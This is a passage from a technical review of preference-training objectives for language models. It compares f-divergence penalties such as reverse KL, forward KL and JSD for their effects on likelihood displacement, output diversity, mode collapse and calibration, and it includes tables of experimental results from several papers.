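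Their second lemma covers the optimum of the altered objective when f is lowest at u = c, where c is at most 1, and some response outside the dataset has at least as high a reward as every response in it. The optimal policy then gives each response in the dataset at most c times its reference probability. For DPO, u log u is lowest at 1/e, so every response in the dataset, chosen or rejected, loses at least 63% of its probability. For χPO, c is 0.57. Pipano and colleagues call a function displacement-resistant if it is lowest at 1 or above, and they treat this as necessary but not sufficient for preventing displacement.

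This test has a serious weakness, because functions f with different lowest points can give the same loss. Adding a · (u − 1) to f, for any constant a, leaves the full divergence unchanged, since u always averages 1 under the reference model. It adds only a constant to f′, which cancels from the loss. With a = −1, the DPO function becomes u log u − u + 1, whose lowest point is at u = 1, so DPO passes the test even though its loss and training are unchanged. The lemma is correct for each altered objective, but the ranking of DPO, χPO and other methods by c depends on how one writes f. JSD passes the test in its usual form and is also convex.

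### SquaredPO and its results

SquaredPO is the f-DPO loss for f(u) = ½(log u)². Its implicit reward is β · (log u)/u, which Pipano and colleagues interpret as DPO with an adaptive coefficient, β/u. This coefficient grows when a chosen response loses probability, and they expect that to push the probability back up.

They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on Reddit summaries for four passes through the data, updating only small added matrices, and used β = 0.01 for every loss. GPT-4 then compared the trained models' summaries of 512 posts with the original model's.

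| Epochs | DPO | χPO | SquaredPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8 ± 1.0% | 51.2 ± 0.8% | 50.8 ± 0.7% |
| 2 | 45.0 ± 1.1% | 48.9 ± 1.1% | 50.6 ± 1.1% |
| 4 | 34.7 ± 1.3% | 48.3 ± 1.1% | 51.0 ± 0.7% |

DPO became much worse with further training, while SquaredPO's performance stayed about the same. After one epoch, the three models scored almost the same on general benchmarks, with length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 win rates between 29.2% and 29.6% and MT-Bench scores between 7.90 and 7.93.

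Chosen responses still lost probability under SquaredPO, but less than under DPO. Among those whose probability fell in the first epoch, 99.6% kept losing probability in each of the next three epochs with DPO, compared with 4.2% with SquaredPO. On a different dataset with Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct, the shares were 35.6% with DPO and 1.6% with SquaredPO.

The adaptive β only partly explains these results, because the coefficient also grows for rejected responses, and it grows faster for them. At log-ratios of −3 for the chosen response and −5 for the rejected one, the coefficients are 20β and 148β. Lowering both log-ratios by another unit more than triples the margin, so training can still reduce the loss by making both responses less likely.

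SquaredPO more likely limits the damage by stopping early. At those log-ratios and β = 0.01, the pair's weight in the gradient is already down to 0.001 under SquaredPO, compared with 0.495 under DPO. If the chosen response keeps its reference probability, SquaredPO's weight falls to 0.1 when the rejected response is about 55 times less likely than before, a log-ratio gap of 4. At the same β, DPO would need a gap of 220 to reach that weight. To reach it at a gap of 4, DPO would need a β of about 0.55.

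SquaredPO also limits how far the probability of a chosen response can rise. Its implicit reward peaks at a ratio of u = 2.7 and then declines, so that ratios of 2 and 4 have the same implicit reward. Past the peak, the loss pushes the probability of a chosen response back down.

The win rates fit this account, because SquaredPO's win rate against the untrained model never rose more than about one point above 50%. Much of its robustness may therefore come from changing the model very little. Pipano and colleagues point out that they used standard DPO settings and did not tune SquaredPO, so its results could improve. Tuning could also improve DPO over several epochs, since β = 0.01 allows very large changes. A comparison at equal KL divergence from the reference model would show whether SquaredPO offers more than a stronger penalty.

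## How the penalty affects output quality and diversity

Developers who replace the reverse KL penalty usually want more varied responses. Wang and colleagues tested this with f-DPO on film reviews and dialogue, and found that penalties closer to forward KL gave more variety but lower accuracy. But they appear to have used the same β for every penalty, so their results partly reflect differences in penalty strength.

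### Film reviews and dialogue

In the film-review experiment, f-DPO earned more reward than PPO at the same divergence. Wang and colleagues ran PPO at four values of β from 0.01 to 0.3, but f-DPO only at 0.1. They also measured the entropy of the f-DPO models' outputs, which is higher when the text is less predictable. Entropy was lowest with reverse KL, higher with JSD, higher still with the α-divergences, and highest with forward KL.

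Wang and colleagues then trained Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic's dialogue dataset and sampled 25 responses to each test prompt. The table gives the results from their September 2023 preprint, which they published in 2024 at ICLR, a machine learning conference. Self-BLEU measures how much the responses overlap in wording, so a lower value means more variety. Distinct-2 is the number of different two-word sequences divided by the total number of two-word sequences.

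| Penalty | Accuracy | Entropy | Self-BLEU | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 67.19% | 12.25 | 0.880 | 0.151 |
| JSD | 66.80% | 12.31 | 0.878 | 0.159 |
| α = 0.3 | 59.77% | 12.85 | 0.849 | 0.199 |
| α = 0.5 | 61.72% | 12.90 | 0.841 | 0.206 |
| α = 0.7 | 57.42% | 12.98 | 0.839 | 0.202 |
| Forward KL | 54.30% | 13.01 | 0.834 | 0.210 |

Accuracy in DPO experiments usually means the share of held-out pairs for which the implicit reward is higher for the chosen response. It measures how well the model ranks existing responses, which is only indirect evidence of the quality of the responses it writes. All six accuracies are multiples of 1/256, which suggests a test on 256 pairs and a standard error of about 3 points. If so, reverse KL and JSD differ by a single pair. The 13-point gap between reverse and forward KL is too large to be chance, but forward KL's 54.30% is hardly better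 than guessing.

Sampling temperature had a larger effect on variety than the penalty did. Raising it from 1.0 to 1.4 increased the reverse KL model's distinct-2 from 0.151 to 0.657, while switching to forward KL at temperature 1.0 increased it only to 0.210. Wang and colleagues did not measure quality at each temperature, so their results don't show which change gives more variety for the same loss of quality. Text can also become more varied by becoming less coherent, and none of the three diversity measures would detect that.

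Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 compare the models' answers to MT-Bench questions. f-DPO did about as well as PPO with the same penalty in the loss, and sometimes significantly better. The answers were generally poor. In one published example, GPT-4 chose the f-DPO model's explanation of molecular biology, even though it repeated the same sentence about ribosomes, because PPO's answer was less accurate.

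GPT-4 also compared the f-DPO models with one another. JSD beat both reverse KL and the α-divergences, and the α-divergences narrowly beat forward KL. But JSD's outputs were hardly more diverse than reverse KL's, and their Self-BLEU was slightly worse at temperatures of 0.6 and 1.4.

### The effect of using one β

The dialogue runs followed the settings of Rafailov and colleagues, whose default β is 0.1. At that value, the forward KL loss stops changing the model much earlier than the DPO loss, so the forward KL model may be diverse only because it learned little. Its low accuracy fits this explanation. The entropy of the model before preference training would help test this explanation, but the table does not include it.

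Raising β can, in some cases, preserve as much diversity as changing the penalty. Suppose the reference model gives two responses equal probability and 70% of labellers favour one. At β = 0.1, the best fit leaves the weaker response with 0.02% of the probability under reverse KL, 0.007% under JSD and 5.6% under forward KL. Standard DPO, which uses reverse KL, would also leave it with 5.6% if β were tripled to 0.3.

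Switching to forward KL is not equivalent to strengthening the reverse KL penalty for prompts with many responses, because the two penalties also distribute probability differently. To separate this difference from the effect of penalty strength, researchers would need to train models with each penalty at several values of β and compare their quality at equal diversity. Wang and colleagues trained dialogue models at β = 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9, but reported only calibration for those runs. Their results show that the choice of penalty matters at a fixed β, but not that forward KL gives a better trade-off between quality and diversity than a stronger reverse KL penalty.

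### What decides how many good answers survive

Wang and colleagues explain the pattern by classifying divergences as mode-seeking or mass-covering. GX-Chen and colleagues reject these labels for divergences used as penalties, and ask instead whether the target policy gives every high-reward response a high probability. For a reverse KL penalty, the ratio formula for π* shows that the answer depends only on the reference probabilities, the reward gap and β.

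If two responses are equally likely under the reference model and their rewards differ by 0.1, setting β = 0.001, a reportedly common value, makes the higher-reward response about 10⁴³ times as likely as the other.

When two outputs earn equal rewards, the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the reference model. Equal rewards are the usual case in mathematics, where every correct answer earns 1. A correct solution that was 1,000 times rarer than another before training is still 1,000 times rarer under the target distribution. The same holds for a forward KL penalty.

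When two responses differ in both reward and reference probability, β determines which is more likely. Under a reverse KL penalty, they are equally likely when β equals the difference in reward divided by the difference in reference log-probability. GX-Chen and colleagues tested this on a small artificial problem with two good regions. One had a reward of 0.75 and a reference log-probability of −4.05, and the other had a reward of 1 and a reference log-probability of −5.95. By the formula, the favored region should change at β = 0.25/1.90, or about 0.13, and the trained policy switched regions between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

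The next table shows the optimal policy under each penalty for a prompt with a common good answer, a rare good answer that scores slightly higher, and a group of wrong answers.

| Penalty | β | Common good answer (reward 0.9) | Rare good answer (reward 1) | Wrong answers (reward 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | – | 20% | 2% | 78% |
| Reverse KL | 1 | 37% | 4% | 59% |
| Reverse KL | 0.15 | 83% | 16% | 0.8% |
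| Reverse KL | 0.01 | 0.05% | 99.95% | under 0.01% |
| Forward KL | 1 | 40% | 5% | 56% |
| Forward KL | 0.1 | 19% | 73% | 8% |
| Forward KL | 0.01 | 2% | 97% | 0.8% |

Under both penalties, a small β concentrates nearly all the probability on one answer. This happens more gradually with forward KL, but some of the variety it preserves is wrong answers. When wrong answers get 0.8% of the probability under both penalties, reverse KL keeps a substantial share on each good answer, while forward KL puts 97% on one. The forward KL policy earns a higher average reward because it favours the answer that scores 1, but this is an advantage only if the 0.1 gap in reward reflects a real difference in quality rather than an error in the reward model.

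### Why training can narrow further than the target

Training can leave a model with less varied outputs than its target policy would produce. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to output either 1 or 2 at random, with a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. Across several values of β and several random seeds, all but one of the runs without their fix collapsed onto a single number, usually 1, which the starting model already favoured. Under the ratio formula, the target keeps the starting model's balance between the two numbers, so the collapsed models were much less varied than the target unless that balance was already extremely uneven.

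A weak penalty makes this easy. If the reference model is equally likely to output 1 or 2, never outputting one of them adds log 2, or 0.69 nats, to the reverse KL. At β = 0.001, that lowers the objective by only 0.0007, compared with a reward of 1 for a correct answer. The balanced policy is still the optimum, but the penalty does almost nothing to correct the model if random sampling reinforces one number more than the other.

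*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this problem to maximising expected reward, rather than to weak regularisation or insufficient exploration. Expected reward is the same however a policy divides its probability among equally good outcomes, so maximising it does not favour policies that keep them all. On an artificial grid with several equally good destinations, GRPO put most of its probability on one of them. A version of GRPO that rescales rewards by the inverse of each outcome's probability reached all the destinations in nearly the right proportions.

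### MARA

GX-Chen and colleagues' own fix, mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), changes the reward so that the target becomes diverse. The developer sets a threshold for a good response. Within each batch, the method picks an anchor z, the good response with the highest reference probability. Every other good response y then receives the reward

r(z) + β · (log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y)),

while responses below the threshold keep their original rewards. Putting this reward into the formula for π* cancels π_ref(y), so every good response has the same probability under the target. The adjustment can be small. At β = 0.01, a response 100 times rarer than the anchor gains 0.046.

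In the task with the numbers 1 and 2, many MARA runs produced both in nearly equal proportions while still learning the format. This worked with both KL penalties, although the cancellation is exact only for reverse KL.

For good responses, MARA in effect replaces the penalty for diverging from the reference model with an entropy bonus. This suits tasks with only a few valid answers. But in long text, the number of acceptable strings grows enormously with length, so a target that treats them all equally puts most of its probability on very long responses. Limited training and a small β may keep a real model from doing this.

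GX-Chen and colleagues also trained Qwen3-1.7B on user requests and tested it on creative questions. They used one reward model for training and another to score the test responses. The baselines were GRPO and RLOO, a policy-gradient method that compares each response's reward with the average reward of the others in its group. The last column shows the number of meaningfully different answers per prompt.

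| Training | Training reward | Separate reward model | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.94 | 1.17 ± 0.08 | 4.01 ± 0.25 |
| GRPO | 14.80 | 1.32 ± 0.10 | 3.96 ± 0.25 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.28 ± 0.10 | 3.88 ± 0.24 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 15.42 | 1.45 ± 0.10 | 4.14 ± 0.23 |
| MARA, forward KL | 15.33 | 1.60 ± 0.11 | 4.62 ± 0.26 |

The reverse KL version's leads over RLOO are within the margin of error. The forward KL version leads by about two standard errors on both the separate reward and the number of distinct answers. Both versions are compared with the same single RLOO run, so part of the forward KL version's lead may come from the penalty rather than from MARA. All the trained models scored below the untrained one on a measure of variety in meaning.

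Models that design drug molecules showed smaller gains. At the stricter of two quality thresholds, MARA found 11% to 12% more unique high-scoring molecules than the standard method, REINVENT, though the results varied a lot between runs. MARA's molecules did not cover a wider range of chemical structures than REINVENT's.

### One try and many tries

For mathematics and code, researchers often measure diversity by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Suppose one model always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest, while another solves each problem 30% of the time. The first model has the higher pass@1 (50% versus 30%), but its pass@16 is still 50%, while the second model's is 99.7%.

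Reinforcement learning on checkable answers often raises pass@1 but lowers pass@k. On the training problems, the fall in pass@k must come from the training process rather than the target policy, although researchers commonly blame the reverse KL penalty. When correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, the target policy multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^(1/β) on every problem, which raises pass@k for every k. If the reference model solves a problem 1% of the time, the target at β = 0.1 solves it 99.6% of the time. The optimum under a forward KL penalty also raises the chance of a correct answer on every problem. During training, however, the model may, for example, never sample a correct answer to a hard problem, or updates for one problem may harm its performance on another.

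Pass@k also doesn't measure the variety of correct answers. In GX-Chen and colleagues' task, a model that always outputs 1 has perfect pass@k and no diversity. A penalty could therefore improve one without improving the other.

### Rehearsing the starting model's answers

*The Choice of Divergence* (Li et al., 2026) makes the strongest case for mass-covering penalties. Its method, DPH-RL, uses forward KL or JSD and samples responses from the initial model. In experiments on mathematics and SQL query generation, DPH-RL improved both pass@1 and pass@k and kept the model from losing skills on other tasks.

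The forward KL penalty works much like supervised fine-tuning on the initial model's responses, so it trains the model to keep producing answers it could write at the start. *The Choice of Divergence* calls this rehearsal. Because the initial model never changes, its responses can come from a fixed dataset, and training does not need a reference model in memory.

The penalty in DPH-RL differs from the forward KL in standard GRPO, which arises from using the k3 estimator in the loss. GRPO evaluates the penalty only on responses from the current model. If the model has stopped using an approach to a problem, that approach no longer appears in the samples, so the penalty cannot restore it. DPH-RL continues to train on examples of the approach, so its benefit may depend as much on where the samples come from as on the divergence.

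*SAGE* (2026) reviews earlier attempts to weaken or replace the reverse KL penalty less favourably. It reports that such changes can improve pass@k but often make training unstable, which leads to reward exploitation or a lower pass@1.

### An experiment that favours reverse KL

*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* found that reverse KL did better than forward KL, including when measured by success over many attempts. Its method, FRPO, takes the usual GRPO advantage and subtracts β times the sum of the log-ratios from the current token to the end of the response.

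To compare the two directions of the KL divergence, the researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B with k3-type estimators of each. The table gives pass@16 on six mathematics benchmarks. In the runs marked "with baseline", they subtracted an estimate of the average penalty so that the penalty would not push every token the same way.

| Benchmark | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Forward KL, with baseline | Reverse KL, with baseline |
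|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 75.6 | 84.8 | 75.2 | 68.3 |
| AIME24 | 22.3 | 32.2 | 20.7 | 20.6 |
| AIME25 | 18.9 | 11.8 | 10.5 | 19.9 |
| AMC23 | 70.6 | 79.2 | 72.7 | 76.4 |
| OlympiadBench | 53.1 | 58.6 | 52.5 | 54.1 |
| MinervaMath | 46.4 | 48.0 | 46.9 | 47.8 |

Without the baseline, reverse KL scored higher than forward KL on five of the six benchmarks and led by an average of 4.6 points. The researchers suggest that forward KL keeps entropy higher than is useful for mathematics. With the baseline, the average lead fell to 1.5 points. Subtracting the baseline also lowered the reverse KL model's MATH500 score by 16.5 points, which is more than any difference between reverse and forward KL. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that reverse KL is better in general.

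Differences in the source of the samples may explain the conflict with *The Choice of Divergence*. The FRPO experiment estimates forward KL from the current model's responses, so it tests a noisy penalty without rehearsal, whereas DPH-RL gets its samples from the initial model. The choice between pass@1 and pass@k does not explain the conflict, because both papers report results for many attempts.

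The main FRPO results also suggest that the effect of a penalty depends on the model. The next table shows pass@16 averaged over the same six benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | GRPO without KL | GRPO with k3 in the loss | FRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 36.2 | 49.5 | 50.9 | 52.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 47.5 | 59.1 | 68.3 | 66.6 |
| Qwen3-30B | 55.6 | 64.6 | 61.8 | 72.6 |

Adding the k3 penalty to GRPO raised the 4-billion-parameter model's average by 9 points but lowered the 30-billion-parameter model's by 3. FRPO, which uses reverse KL, did best on the smallest and largest models. Every trained model in the table beat its starting model on all six benchmarks, so these runs show no loss of coverage at 16 attempts. A loss might appear with more attempts or longer training.

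### Collapse late in training

Huang, Xu and Li (2026) found in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* that neither a KL nor a JSD penalty prevented a sudden late fall in accuracy. They trained Qwen and Phi models with GRPO, the related methods DAPO and GSPO, and GRPO plus each penalty. Under all five methods, accuracy on AIME26, a set of competition mathematics problems, rose at first but eventually collapsed.

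They attribute the collapse to a loss of strategies, which they define as groups of responses whose probabilities rise and fall together during training. On mathematics problems, these groups largely matched recognisable solution methods. In their theory, training concentrates probability on a single strategy for each problem, but good accuracy across many problems requires the model to keep several.

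They prove, similarly to GX-Chen and colleagues, that the optimal policy under a KL or JSD penalty puts nearly all its probability on the best strategy if the reward gap between that strategy and the next best, divided by β, is large enough. The proof treats each strategy as a single option with a fixed reward, which makes the concentration more extreme. Suppose the reference model uses two strategies equally often, and they succeed 90% and 80% of the time. With fixed rewards of 0.9 and 0.8 and β = 0.01, the optimal policy under reverse KL uses the first strategy 22,000 times as often as the second. But if the policy can choose individual responses, it can also avoid the failed attempts within each strategy, and the optimal policy then uses the two strategies 53% and 47% of the time.

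The theorem therefore applies best when training can shift the model between strategies more easily than it can make each strategy more reliable. The experiments are stronger evidence that the penalties can fail. They are compatible with the gains in *The Choice of Divergence*, because a penalty can preserve coverage for much of a run and still not prevent collapse if training continues long enough.

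Huang, Xu and Li propose preserving strategies directly. In their method, Mesh Learning, a second language model briefly describes several approaches to each training problem. The model in training tries each approach, and an extra loss term keeps any one approach from improving much faster than the others. The method beat strong baselines by up to 13.4 percentage points on Qwen models and 11.5 on Phi models, across tests of mathematics, science and programming. Some of this gain may come from the second model's knowledge of how to solve the problems, which was unavailable in the runs that used only a divergence penalty.

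## How preference training and the penalty affect calibration

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Pretrained language models are often well calibrated on factual questions, but preference training tends to make them overconfident. Much of this overconfidence comes from the objective that DPO and PPO share, which concentrates probability on fewer answers. This reduces variety and also raises the model's confidence in whichever answer it favours. Using a different divergence in the penalty changes the size of the effect but does not remove it.

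### Expected calibration error

The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort a model's predictions into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of predictions:

ECE = Σ (n_b/n) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here is an example with 100 predictions in three bins.

| Confidence bin | Predictions | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
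|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–70% | 20 | 60% | 55% | 5 points | 1 point |
| 70–90% | 30 | 80% | 60% | 20 points | 6 points |
| 90–100% | 50 | 96% | 80% | 16 points | 8 points |

The ECE is 15%. Since the model is overconfident in every bin, this equals its average confidence (84%) minus its overall accuracy (69%).

A model can have a low ECE and still know little. One that gives each of four options a probability of 25% has an ECE of zero but is right only a quarter of the time. A model can also have a low ECE when its confidence does not help to find mistakes. If the model in the table reported 69% for every answer, its ECE would be zero, but its right and wrong answers would have the same confidence. The area under the curve (AUC) measures how well confidence separates the two, as the chance that a correct answer has higher confidence than a wrong one.

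ECE values from different papers are hard to compare. Some researchers use only the most probable option and others use all of them, and they also draw the bins differently.

### Three meanings of calibration

In work on factual questions, confidence usually means the probability the model assigns to an answer. For multiple-choice questions, this is the probability of the letter A, B, C or D. For open questions, researchers can estimate it by sampling many responses and counting how many have the same meaning.

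A preference model's confidence is the share of people it predicts will prefer one response to another. In DPO, this share is σ(m), where m is the margin between the two responses' implicit rewards. The model is calibrated in this sense if people choose the favoured response in 70% of the pairs where it predicts 70%.

A model can also state its confidence in words, for example by writing that it is 90% sure.

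A DPO model's implicit reward can be calibrated while its output probabilities are badly miscalibrated. In the earlier example where 70% of labellers favour one response, the implicit reward at β = 0.1 predicts that share exactly, but the model's output probabilities give the favoured response 99.98%.

### From base models to chat models

OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 found that the pretrained model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) made its calibration worse. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) adds that this can happen even when accuracy improves.

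*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley et al., 2025) explains why pretraining produces good calibration. Suppose a model is 70% confident on a group of two-option questions but right on only 60% of them. Its average loss is 0.696, and lowering its confidence to 60% would reduce the loss to 0.673. Pretraining minimises this loss, so it should already have made such an easy improvement. To be well calibrated on answers longer than one token, the model must also be able to predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to give each answer.

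In tests on models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, base models were reliably calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but not when they reasoned step by step first. Instruction-tuned models were not reliably calibrated in any format. In a comparison of the base, SFT and DPO versions of one model, the DPO version was clearly miscalibrated.

In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) measured the change in six open models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects. They ran each instruction-tuned model both with plain text and with its chat template, the format that labels text as the user's or the assistant's.

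| Model | ECE, base | ECE, tuned, plain text | ECE, tuned, chat template | Accuracy, base → tuned with chat template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.64% | 11.76% | 16.66% | 62.8% → 69.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.72% | 7.96% | 10.87% | 74.0% → 79.3% |
| Qwen3 4B | 4.25% | 23.95% | 24.15% | 67.7% → 73.0% |
| Qwen3 30B | 3.97% | 11.34% | 13.73% | 81.4% → 83.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6.19% | 38.35% | 42.14% | 49.5% → 58.1% |
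| Gemma 3 27B | 10.28% | 22.26% | 24.53% | 73.0% → 74.5% |

Instruction tuning raised ECE by 13 points on average, and the chat template added almost 3 more. In both Llama and Qwen, ECE rose less in the larger model.

These comparisons cover everything developers did after pretraining, so they do not isolate the effect of preference training. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) found that supervised fine-tuning on general instruction datasets can also make calibration much worse. Label smoothing, which trains the model towards slightly less than full certainty, reduced calibration error with little loss of accuracy.

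### Confidence in the model's own answers

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also asked the models how confident they were in a given answer. They placed the same answer either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had written it, or in the user's turn. They measured confidence in three ways: the probability the model gave the word "true" when asked whether the answer was correct, a stated percentage, and a choice from seven phrases ranging from "very low" to "very high".

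| Measure of confidence | Average ECE, base models | Average ECE, tuned models with chat template | Extra confidence when the answer appears as the model's own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "true" | 10% | 29% | 16 points |
| Stated percentage | 39% | 61% | 18 points |
| Chosen phrase | 34% | 50% | 27 points |

Moving the answer to the user's turn reduced the tuned models' ECE by 10, 18 and 26 points on the three measures. This requires no training, but it works by correcting for a bias in how the models judge text, and the models stay overconfident.

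The ECE for stated confidence is high partly because the researchers asked about all four options of each question, only a quarter of which were correct. A model that states 86% for every option would have an ECE of 61%. Tian and colleagues found earlier that tuned models' stated confidence was better calibrated than their token probabilities, so which measure is better calibrated seems to depend on the test.

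Reward models may contribute to overconfidence in models trained with PPO. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) found that reward models often give higher scores to responses that express high confidence, whether or not they are correct. PPO then reinforces the confident wording. The paper proposes correcting either the reward model or the way PPO calculates rewards, and also tests a variant of DPO trained on calibration data.

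### Why maximising reward makes a model overconfident

Even a perfectly accurate reward can make a calibrated model overconfident. Suppose a model faces many similar questions with two possible answers, A and B. It gives A a probability of 60%, and A is right 60% of the time. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the model's average reward is 0.52, because it samples B 40% of the time. Always choosing A would raise the average to 0.60. Training on this reward therefore pushes the model towards certainty, whereas pretraining would keep it at 60%.

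The penalty limits this push. The model cannot distinguish the questions, so the target policy depends on the average rewards, which are 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. The next table shows the target policy's confidence in A. For JSD, which is scaled here as Wang and colleagues scale it, the β values are twice as large so that all the penalties are equally strong near the reference model.

| Penalty | β = 1 (JSD: 2) | β = 0.1 (JSD: 0.2) | β = 0.01 (JSD: 0.02) |
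|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 64.7% | 91.7% | over 99.99% |
| JSD | 64.6% | 88.8% | over 99.99% |
| Forward KL | 64.6% | 85.2% | 98.1% |

A is still right only 60% of the time, so every entry in the table is overconfident. Forward KL does somewhat better than reverse KL when β is small, but raising β improves calibration far more than changing the divergence. The problem occurs with every f-divergence whose f is smooth and convex, because the answer with the highest expected reward always gains probability. The three penalties give nearly the same results at β = 1, where the policy stays close to the reference.

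Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, argue similarly about PPO and GRPO but leave out the penalty. They conclude that training pushes the probability of any answer with even a slight advantage close to 1. With a penalty, the target probability stays below 1, although at small values of β the difference hardly matters.

Preference pairs can push confidence even higher. If labellers always choose the right answer, 60% of the labels on these similar questions favour A. The Bradley-Terry reward gap is then log 1.5, or 0.41, about twice the gap of 0.2 in the example above. With a reverse KL penalty and β = 0.1, the target gives A a probability of 98.9%. DPO and PPO share this target, so the overconfidence is not specific to either method.

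### Preference collapse

In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) call the same problem "preference collapse". After preference training, the model gives the chosen response in a pair a larger share of the probability than the share of people who prefer it. They argue that this effect carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one letter, whether or not it is correct.

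The formula for the target policy supports the first part of this argument. If the reference model assigns two responses equal probability and β = 0.1, the target policy gives the preferred response 88% of the pair's probability when 55% of people prefer it, and 98% when 60% do. Unanimous labels make the problem worse because DPO then has no finite optimal margin between the two responses.

The evidence that collapse on preference pairs carries over to multiple-choice questions is weaker. Xiao, Hou and colleagues show that preference-trained models are overconfident on these questions, but they do not vary the preference training to test whether more collapse leads to more overconfidence. The overconfidence may also have another cause, since in the calculation with A and B, a reward for correct answers produces it directly.

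### Repairing calibration after training

Xiao, Hou and colleagues also tested a repair, calibration-aware fine-tuning (CFT), on four models. They combined three multiple-choice datasets, trained each model on 3,000 questions and tested it on 2,000 others. CFT is ordinary supervised fine-tuning that raises the log-probability of the correct letter, which penalises confident mistakes heavily.

They compared CFT with temperature scaling, the standard method for correcting calibration, which divides the model's scores for the options by a constant chosen using labelled questions. A constant above 1 lowers confidence without changing which option the model ranks first.

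| Model | Training, as the paper labels it | ECE before | Temperature scaling | CFT | Accuracy before → after CFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | DPO | 19.53% | 11.26% | 2.39% | 62.3% → 64.1% |
| OLMo 2 7B | DPO | 15.55% | 6.65% | 5.44% | 62.1% → 66.1% |
| Mistral-7B | DPO | 20.10% | 8.02% | 6.51% | 63.3% → 65.1% |
| Vicuna-7B | RLHF | 14.22% | 5.98% | 3.79% | 43.4% → 44.8% |

CFT reduced ECE from 14.22–20.10% to 2.39–6.51% and slightly improved accuracy. It also helped on ARC-Challenge, a science test outside the training data, and barely changed the models' results on preference benchmarks.

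The table does not show whether DPO harms calibration more than PPO. Vicuna is the only model labeled RLHF, but its developers trained it by supervised fine-tuning on ChatGPT conversations that users had shared. It also differs from the other models in its base model and accuracy.

A second version of the method also trains the model to predict the question text and adds a term that penalises miscalibration. It raised Llama's accuracy to 83.4%, but the ECE was 8.97%. Xiao, Hou and colleagues explain this with a theory that a model above a certain accuracy can no longer be perfectly calibrated. In principle, the ECE in the table has no such limit, because a model can keep its top choice on every question and report its average accuracy as its confidence, which brings ECE to zero without changing accuracy. The trade-off they observed therefore comes from their training method.

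### A retest with different results

Some of the same researchers retested CFT a year later in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), using the same four models but different training settings and a somewhat different mix of questions. After CFT on questions like those in the test, every model had an ECE of about 24%, compared with 2–7% in the first paper. The models' ECE before any repair had also changed, to 33.51% for Mistral and 5.81% for Vicuna. CFT may still work with the right settings, but its original results are evidently sensitive to them.

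Jin and colleagues propose another fix, CALM, which adjusts the training loss. CALM learns a scale and a shift for each token's score to make the model's predictions on held-out questions less concentrated. At the same time, it trains the model to fit the correct answers under those adjustments, which is meant to keep the model from losing accuracy as it becomes less confident.

The main test trained each model on general instructions and measured ECE on multiple-choice questions.

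| Model | Before | Temperature scaling | CFT | CALM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 17.84% | 25.13% | 17.07% | 10.50% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 11.15% | 6.08% | 18.13% | 8.78% |
| Mistral-7B | 33.51% | 27.35% | 20.43% | 8.22% |
| Vicuna-7B | 5.81% | 9.53% | 17.50% | 3.80% |

CALM improved calibration for all four models, while temperature scaling made it worse for two of them because a constant that suits one kind of question may not suit another. But Mistral's accuracy fell from 59.8% to 51.6% with CALM, and the results for Llama and Mistral varied noticeably between runs. When the training questions resembled the test questions, temperature scaling did better than CALM on all four models, with an ECE between 2% and 6%. Developers who know what kinds of questions a model will get can therefore use temperature scaling, which is simpler.

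On open-ended questions, Jin and colleagues measured confidence by grouping sampled answers with the same meaning. CALM reduced the average ECE from an already low 8.5% to 6.7%.

### f-DPO's bound on calibration error

If preference training harms calibration by moving the model away from its reference, a small divergence should limit the harm. Wang and colleagues offer a theorem to this effect. For any two models, they bound the difference in ECE by the average over prompts of

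2√(2 · KL), or 4√(2 · JSD),

where KL or JSD is the divergence between the two models' distributions for a prompt. JSD here has its usual scale. The proof bounds the change in calibration by the total variation distance between the models, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. It then uses Pinsker's inequality to bound that distance by the KL.

ECE is never more than 1, so the bound is uninformative once KL reaches 0.125 nats or JSD reaches 0.031. Moving the probabilities of two answers from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.98, 0.02) gives a reverse KL of 0.60 nats and a bound of 2.2. Even a move to (0.55, 0.45), with a KL of only 0.005 nats, gives a bound of 0.20. In Kruzhilov's DPO runs with very small β, the KL exceeded 0.5 nats per token, so the bound would be uninformative even for a one-token answer.

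The bound also gives no reason to prefer one penalty or training method over another, because it applies to any two models, however they were trained. A model trained with a JSD penalty also has a forward and a reverse KL from its reference, so the bounds for all three divergences apply to it.

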